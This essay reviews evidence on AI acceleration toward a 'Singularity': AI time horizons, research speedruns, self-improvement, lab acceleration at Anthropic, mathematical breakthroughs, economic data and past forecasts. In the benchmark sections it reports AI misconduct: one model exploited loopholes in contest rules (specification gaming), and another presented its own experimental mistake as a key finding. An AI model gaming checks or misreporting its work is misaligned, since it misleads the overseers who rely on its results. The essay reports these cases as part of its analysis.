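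*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

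The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR warned in May that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. The update adds much longer tasks, but the times humans need for them are partly estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a timed task. The people METR times are also new to the project, so they are slower than an employee who already knows the code. A task rated at one week may take that employee only a few days.

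Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's graph less impressive, but not the recent part, because above 30 minutes longer tasks are harder for AI.

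### Tests of AI research

Three older benchmarks test research skills directly. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems and compares AI with experts who had eight hours for each. PaperBench tests whether AI can reproduce the results of 20 research papers from scratch, and graders check thousands of small requirements. MLE-Bench uses 75 past data-science competitions and counts how often AI would have won a medal.

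In July, METR (2026) noted that AI beat people on RE-Bench and PaperBench when both had small budgets and lost when both had large ones. METR also noted that an AI may do well on textbook problems but fail to improve on methods that experts have spent years refining. Newer tests therefore often start from the best human result so far.

One popular test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. By March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. The training runs are tiny compared with those of leading models, but contestants invented an optimiser called Muon that is now widely used.

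METR estimated that contestants spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, on each further 1 per cent of improvement. It then let several AI models work on the record and looked for the budget at which a person would have done equally well, which it calls the "expenditure horizon". Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, enough human labour for an improvement of about 1.2 per cent, or one second. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation between runs.

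An AI that can beat a person on a budget of $1,000 won't produce a hundred times the gain just because a company runs it a hundred times. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An AI that can reach only the low branches picks them quickly, leaving nothing for the next copy. Adding copies produces an explosion only if the AI can also reach higher branches, or if its discoveries keep lowering them.

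Later models do reach higher. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results of 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest, without human help. The scores show how much of the gap between the starting recipe and a reference result each model's best run closed:

| Model | Share of the gap closed | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
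| Kimi K3 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 ran the longest, but it and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the best runs on equal budgets. Results vary a lot from run to run, so small differences in the table mean little. Some of the models discovered, without being told, that the same recipe gives slightly different results even with the same random starting point, and they redesigned their experiments to take advantage of this.

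Fable also did well in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, while Fable took a different approach, changing the size of the images during training. Researchers had used that idea elsewhere, so this was more a good use of a known method than an invention. As the title suggests, Fable was also good at exploiting loopholes in the rules, so anyone running such a contest has to check how the AI got its score.

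METR's July figures were out of date within months, and Fable 5 is no longer the strongest model. In November METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably still could not fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) gave an early answer of "No", based on another new test.

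### Research judgement

A speedrun gives the AI an exact target to improve and measures the result by time. Researchers also have to decide which problem to work on, whether an experiment went wrong, and what the results mean. METR's November update included tasks of this kind, and AI did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

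The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on work its staff do every day, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff grade the output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

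A score of 82 per cent doesn't mean that AI has done 82 per cent of the work, because models may be collecting the easy points, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the previous round in October. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader of the report would have had to find the mistake and rerun the experiment, and might have been better off without the AI's help.

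In the November round, models showed similar weaknesses in research. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These failures are good evidence that AI could not yet run Epoch's research alone, but "none on any task" understates what AI can do. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, AI will always fail most of the remaining ones, however many it can do in total. Scores can also change quickly. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 per cent. Within weeks, Anthropic's next model gained 17 points, while OpenAI's gained none.

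### Systems that train on their own output

A model that rates its own work above better work is poorly suited to training its successor. This matters because developers already train AI on AI-written text. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that such training works when the answers can be checked, as in programming and mathematics, but deteriorates when they can't.

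In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and developers train it only on the reasoning that passes a filter. In a newer method, Absolute Zero, the model also sets the problems, and a computer checks the solutions by running the code. Liu and colleagues describe both as ways for a model to improve through experience it generates itself. AlphaGo Zero could do the same with Go because the rules of the game determined who had won.

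Without a check, the results are much weaker. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and note that it stops helping after a few rounds. In other experiments, models that tried to correct their own reasoning often made it worse. Chen and colleagues cite a study of nine models translating literature across seven language pairs. Revision improved style more than accuracy and made the text more like the revising model's usual output.

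Some simple arithmetic shows why the check matters. Suppose a model keeps only the answers that a checker accepts, and the checker accepts 95 per cent of correct ones. The share of the kept answers that are correct then depends on how many wrong ones it lets through:

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | If 60% of the model's answers are correct | If 5% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 5% |
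| 50% | 74% | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 83% |

In the first row, the checker has the same blind spots as the model, as it might if the model judges itself, so the filtering achieves nothing. In the second row, a mediocre checker helps somewhat on easy problems but is nearly useless on hard ones. Frontier AI research consists mostly of hard problems, so a self-improving AI needs better checks as it advances.

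Another danger is model collapse. A model's training data contains few examples of anything rare, so the model tends to produce even fewer. If its successor trains on that output, rare things become rarer, and after several generations they can disappear. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which even a very small share of model-generated data caused collapse. A checker that removes wrong answers doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the correct answers can all be alike.

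Chen and colleagues rank ways of checking an AI system's work, from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's self-assessment. They find that the systems with the best checks have improved the most. The pattern is convincing, though most of the papers they surveyed were only months old, and AI companies publish only part of what they do. The pattern helps explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in minutes, than in judging whether a question is worth a year of research, which nobody can check in advance.

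### Whether the gains compound

In almost all the systems Chen and colleagues surveyed, people still audit the results, and the standard for "better" comes from outside the system. Liu and colleagues point out that such a system can produce a series of better versions without any change to the procedure that updates it. Zhang and colleagues found no deployed system that had convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

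The speedruns come closer to testing this, because successive models try to improve the training of another model. Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, so later models are getting better at one part of AI research. But the small model that Fable 5 trained can't do research, so it can't improve another model in turn. Fable 5 itself came from a company with human researchers and a great deal of computing power, and the speedruns can't show how much of its advantage over Opus 4.8 came from work by earlier AI.

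A proper test of whether AI self-improvement compounds would give each model the same computers and the same starting point, have it build a successor capable of research, and repeat this for several generations. The gains would be compounding if each successor improved on its predecessor by more than the previous successor had, without taking longer. A single better successor would not be enough, since a process whose improvements soon die out also starts with one.

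Tom Davidson of Forethought responded to METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He wrote that AI was already much better at research than he had realised. He now expects full automation considerably sooner, but he raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately. The research had sped up without running into a shortage of compute, which counts against the most pessimistic economic models. He thinks a shortage could still slow it later, especially if the best new methods appear only in larger training runs.

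## Signs of acceleration in laboratories, science and the economy

In 2026 the leaders of several technology companies announced that the Singularity had begun or was close. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects five such statements, and the speakers meant rather different things.

Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", a claim that can't be tested as worded. Like Sam Altman, Musk has also talked about people having to merge with computers to control superintelligent machines. If he meant the merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil forecasts, the claim was premature.

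Altman said in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) interpreted this to mean that AI can now improve itself. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era*, interpreted it more modestly as a loop in which people use AI to write software and do research that leads to better AI.

The founders of Stripe, a payments company, told investors in August that the Singularity had begun on 1 January. They admitted the term was "fuzzy", according to TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026). They meant a major turning point in long-term trends, which doesn't require a superhuman mind, and their evidence was "a huge increase in the rate of new firm creation".

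*Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) contains the text of a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok. It defines the Singularity as the point where AI makes science and technology as a whole advance so quickly that people struggle to keep up. Clark said that convincing evidence of its start had appeared in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

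| Speaker | What would show the claim wrong |
|---|---|
| Musk | Nothing in particular, until he says which Singularity he means |
| Altman | AI companies' progress has not sped up, or has sped up for reasons other than AI |
| Stripe's founders | The rate of new firm creation falls back to its old trend |
| Clark | Science outside a few fields fails to speed up over the next few years |
| Hassabis | Progress levels off before it gets any steeper |

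Sceptics responded within days. Some of the experts in Mullick's article objected that rapid progress doesn't show that machines are improving themselves, since people set the goals, build the infrastructure and judge the results. This objection counts against ABC's reading of Altman but not against Mullick's. TechSpot noted that people were not yet worshipping machines as overlords, so Stripe was presumably using another definition of the Singularity. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, found two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed about whether it had been met.

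All the speakers also have something to sell. Stripe's founders gave the Singularity as a reason to keep their company private, and *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that 88 per cent of the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms build on Stripe. But the speakers also see data that outsiders don't.

### Inside the laboratories

Altman's claim is the easiest to check, because METR has studied one of his competitors, Anthropic, from the inside. METR staff spent eleven weeks working there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous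 year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, though they think other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

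Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic has also told the public less than it told METR. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

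The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

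### Better algorithms and more code

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated the number. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

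*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves roughly every four and a half months. The method puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, then compares their scores with their training compute. If recent models used less compute than outsiders think, efficiency has probably grown faster.

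Fast progress in algorithms can come from people as well as from AI. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Human researchers developed that method, so one good idea from people can produce a graph that looks like the start of an intelligence explosion.

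The companies report much larger gains in code than in capabilities. By July, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Clark told the IMF audience in October that its researchers were producing almost ten times as much as in the company's first four years. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase means coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

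A large speedup in one task can produce a much smaller speedup in the whole process. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) cite an example from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaEvolve system sped up one component of Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut the model's training time by 1 per cent.

Cotra reasons in the other direction, starting with faster progress and inferring how much faster researchers must be working. Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If the total rises to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their earlier rate. If research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, and that compute stays on its old trend, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour.

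Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The two figures are close, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. Developers in METR's first randomised trial also thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

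If Cotra is roughly right, though, algorithms are improving about three times as fast as before, and the pessimistic model in which unlimited labour can only double research output looks wrong. Anthropic could have exceeded that limit by giving its researchers much more compute for experiments, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out.

A doubled pace is as consistent with the one-off speed-up that Ord described, in which progress settles at a new rate, as it is with the start of an intelligence explosion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But to tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know whether the pace is still rising, and a single comparison between one year and the period before it can't show that.

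### Mathematics and the rest of science

The best evidence for Clark's claim comes from mathematics:

- Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed.
- In September, AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a prize of $1 million.
- In October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems.
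- In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks this might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.
- On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude built a transformation that doesn't.

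Mathematics has accelerated. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and people solved just under two of them a year between 2019 and 2025. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to understand OpenAI's papers. In this one field, people are already struggling to keep up, which is what Clark means by the Singularity.

Clark's claim is about science as a whole, however. Cunningham and Rush looked for changes of pace in public records of discoveries up to August:

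| Record | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in the browser Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Papers on combinatorics posted per month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No sign of acceleration |
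| Fastest known method of multiplying very large matrices | Tiny improvements since 2010 | No new record |

They concluded that the discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematics somewhat, but that the improvement of algorithms had not clearly accelerated. Their conclusion about mathematics is out of date because it predates the September, October and November results. Their conclusion about algorithms is more puzzling, because METR found rapid progress at Anthropic. Secrecy may explain the difference, since an AI company has good reason to keep a better training method to itself, even if it would publish a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

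A rise in discoveries doesn't always have much effect outside the field. In the first half of 2026 the number of known software flaws grew 45 per cent over the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew only 10 per cent. The number exploited may catch up, because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw years after it is disclosed.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined research papers in June and found that language models had mostly led to more research about language models. Papers contained no more theorems, tables or figures than before, and the theorems contained no fewer errors. Authors were publishing more, mainly because they were working in larger teams. Counts like these would miss a few very important discoveries, and they are weak evidence about the second half of the year.

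Most other sciences lack the quick checks that have helped AI in mathematics. Clark points to AI-designed viruses and drugs, and to AI that operates laboratory equipment. These could speed up biology considerably, but patients still take time to respond to a treatment. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. If AI cuts the design time to two months, the drug arrives after a little over eight years instead of ten, which benefits patients but is a far smaller change than the one in mathematics.

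### New firms and new software

Stripe's founders support their claim with figures. Since January, the number of companies formed through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service, has more than doubled, and sign-ups to Stripe have risen 50 per cent in a year, the biggest jump ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median business of 2025 had at the same stage. Stripe's own revenue rose 41 per cent in the first half of the year.

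These numbers are stronger evidence about Stripe's customers than about the economy. Stripe attracts internet and AI companies, and it was growing fast before the start of what it calls the Singularity, with payments up 34 per cent in 2025. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen 20 per cent since 2025 while the formation of larger firms had stayed about the same. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that once required employees. The change is notable, but a designer who leaves her job to sell the same designs alone adds a firm to the statistics without necessarily adding to output.

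The combined revenue of AI companies can be a misleading sign of acceleration, because its growth rate can rise even when each company's stays the same. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If a company with revenue of 100 grows 3.5-fold every year and a rival with revenue of 10 grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

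AI has changed the work of programmers most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 paper, studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers who must meet a target can split their work into smaller changes, so the amount of useful software may have risen by less.

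MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, so it isn't clear that users gained even 30 per cent. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it, and persuade people to use it.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

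The economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether progress in computing was about to sharply accelerate economic growth. His answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other things.

Suppose the price of computing halves relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, people buy four times as much computing relative to other goods and spend twice as much on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 41 per cent more, and their relative spending falls by 29 per cent. As the price keeps falling, the fast-improving sector's share of the economy grows in the first case and shrinks in the second. Something like the second case happened with lighting, which has become thousands of times cheaper over two centuries and is now a small part of household budgets.

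These shares have a large effect on growth. If the fast part of an economy grows by 20 per cent a year and the rest by 1 per cent, the whole economy grows by about 2 per cent when the fast part makes up a twentieth of it, and by 10.5 per cent when it makes up half. The same reasoning applies to production, where the result depends on whether machines can replace workers or only help them.

Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether the economy was moving towards the first case and applied them to American data. Five were negative; productivity growth, for example, was not speeding up. The two positive tests showed that the owners of capital were getting a rising share of income and that computers and software made up a rising share of capital. Both shares were rising so slowly that a singularity would still be about a century or more away.

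The share of capital devoted to computing must now be rising much faster. According to Fortune and Tom's Hardware, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. This spending is better evidence of what investors expect than of what AI has achieved, since companies can overbuild data centres, as they once did railways.

Profits from AI are large but concentrated. Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter. But among companies that use AI, the share reporting any effect on operating profit has stayed at 37 per cent, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. A general shift of income from workers to the owners of machines should eventually show up in far more companies' accounts.

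The US job market is weak but does not look transformed. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0 per cent. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. These figures show no sign of machines replacing workers in general, though they can't rule out a rise in productivity, because a company might produce more without hiring.

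Clark's lecture drew on three scenarios by Anthropic's economists. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the lecture, gives their projections for the American economy in 2030, compared with a baseline of $33.5 trillion and growth of about 2 per cent a year:

| Scenario | GDP above the baseline in 2030 | Rough extra growth per year, if spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
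| Modest | 1.6% | 0.3 points |
| Substantial | 8.3% | 1.6 points |
| Extreme | 32.4% | 6 points |

In the extreme scenario, annual growth reaches 15.4 per cent by about 2030, fast enough to double the economy in just under five years. Only this scenario would satisfy Nordhaus. The modest scenario would be hard to tell from an ordinary period of strong growth, so for several years nobody could use the growth figures to confirm or refute the claim that the Singularity has begun.

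### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect even very capable AI to change the economy slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. They argued that the last step limits the speed of change, because firms have to reorganise, train workers and satisfy regulators, especially where mistakes can kill. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Max More had made a similar argument about computers in 1998.

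Census data reported by Fortune show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 per cent used it every day. IMF staff expect infrastructure and adoption to affect the economic gains from AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026).

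Slow adoption of AI across the economy is a good reason to doubt that an economic singularity is near, but it is weak evidence against a speed-up in AI research. An intelligence explosion would require only a few AI companies to adopt AI, and they have done so very quickly, as the growth in Anthropic's code suggests. Anthropic could double its rate of progress while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy its last product. Slow adoption also protects people less in fields such as computer security, where one attacker can use a new tool without waiting for anyone else to reorganise.

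Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the *AI 2027* scenario team. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until developers built a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be one. They still disagreed about how soon to expect strong AGI.

Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, argues that their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. They don't show that AI is heading in a different direction. A government that expects upheaval in thirty years instead of three still has to prepare, though it has more time to do so.

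### Which Singularity has begun?

Altman's sentence is probably true if he meant only that AI now speeds up work on AI. METR's estimate supports that for Anthropic, and presumably Altman can see something similar at OpenAI. Stricter versions of the Singularity don't fit the evidence yet:

| Version | What it requires | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's, as a feedback loop | AI speeds up AI research | Fits at Anthropic, on METR's estimate |
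| Stripe's | A turning point in long-term trends | Fits new one-person firms, but not larger firms or jobs |
| Clark's | Science advances faster than people can follow | Fits mathematics, and partly computer security, but not science in general |
| Good's | Machines better than people at all intellectual work, designing still better ones | Does not fit, though AI is ahead of people in some tasks |
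| Kurzweil's | People merge with their machines | Does not fit |
| Nordhaus's | Economic growth takes off | Does not fit |

The versions of the Singularity forecast that fit the evidence are the less dramatic ones. Someone can agree with Altman that AI is helping to build better AI and still doubt that this will end in an intelligence explosion. METR could narrow that disagreement by repeating its assessment in a year. If Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed again without faster growth in compute, it would be much harder to believe that the speed-up was a one-off. If progress were still at about twice the old pace, it would be fast enough to transform mathematics, but Good's loop would not yet be a runaway process.

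## Past predictions, expert surveys and current forecasts

Anthropic's pace this year can't show what its pace will be next year, so any date for the Singularity has to be a forecast. Some forecasts are about AGI, and others are about the intelligence explosion that might follow it. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. If AGI arrived in 2029 and progress then settled at a steady rate, Kurzweil's best-known date would be correct even without an intelligence explosion.

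### The enthusiasts' dates

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence. He had also said that he would be surprised if one arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that longer window has four years left. Smith (2026) recalls it as Vinge's famous prediction in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

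Yudkowsky's early predictions were less accurate. Around 2001 his institute's best guess was that its own AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably in 2008 or 2010. In the late 1990s, when he was about twenty, he also expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably kill everyone.

These failures are weaker evidence than they look. If Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had each picked a date with an even chance of being right, all three would have missed one time in eight by bad luck. But Yudkowsky was much more confident than that, and all three predicted dates that were too early, which is a good reason to distrust early dates from enthusiasts. The failures don't count against Good's loop, because his argument for an explosion contains no date.

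### Kurzweil's scorecard

Kurzweil has made far more predictions with specific dates than Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) he graded 147 of them, mostly about 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his own grading, 86 per cent were entirely or essentially correct.

Other people have counted far fewer of Kurzweil's predictions as correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they judged about half of them true or nearly true. When Armstrong repeated this for the 2019 predictions, volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false. Forbes concluded in 2012 that the predictions for 2009 were mostly inaccurate.

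The counts differ mainly because the graders had different ideas of what makes a prediction true. Kurzweil had forecast that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009, but the fastest one that year performed fewer than two quadrillion. Kurzweil replied that Google's computers together amounted to such a machine. He had also predicted that people would create most text by speaking. A generous grader might give him credit for the technology because anyone could buy decent dictation software by 2009, but a strict one would point out that almost everybody still typed.

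Kurzweil is better at predicting what engineers will be able to build than what people will use. That makes his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 more credible, because it is about what AI will be able to do. But the volunteers graded his twenty-year predictions lower than his ten-year ones. That is a reason to have less confidence in his date of 2045 for the Singularity, which he published forty years in advance.

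The 2029 date also has an unusually clear test. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by the end of 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from people by conversation. Under their rules, each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours, which is much harder to pass than a few minutes of chat. A machine could pass and still be unable to run a laboratory, so passing would not show that AGI had arrived in every sense.

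### The sceptics' record

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster computers would not be enough for human-level AI, because its software would first require a detailed scientific understanding of how minds work. They expected this understanding to come slowly, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be and the more specialised each discovery becomes. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

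Nobody can judge that forecast wrong before 2100, but its main premise has already failed. By training large networks on data, developers have built systems that write software and prove famous theorems, without yet understanding in detail how either brains or those networks work. Allen and Greaves could still be right for another reason, such as a shortage of compute.

Aaronson was even more doubtful. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he said that if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He was not convinced that a Singularity would come before 2300, let alone 2045.

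Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. This was a good criticism of Aaronson's guess, but it applied equally to the Singularity Institute's guess of 2008 or 2010, since someone who doesn't know how to build AI can't know that it is close either.

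Aaronson has since changed his mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the Singularity "has already started" but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He wrote this in September, a week after news that AI had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. He said that twenty years earlier, that month's news would have looked to him like the start of a Singularity.

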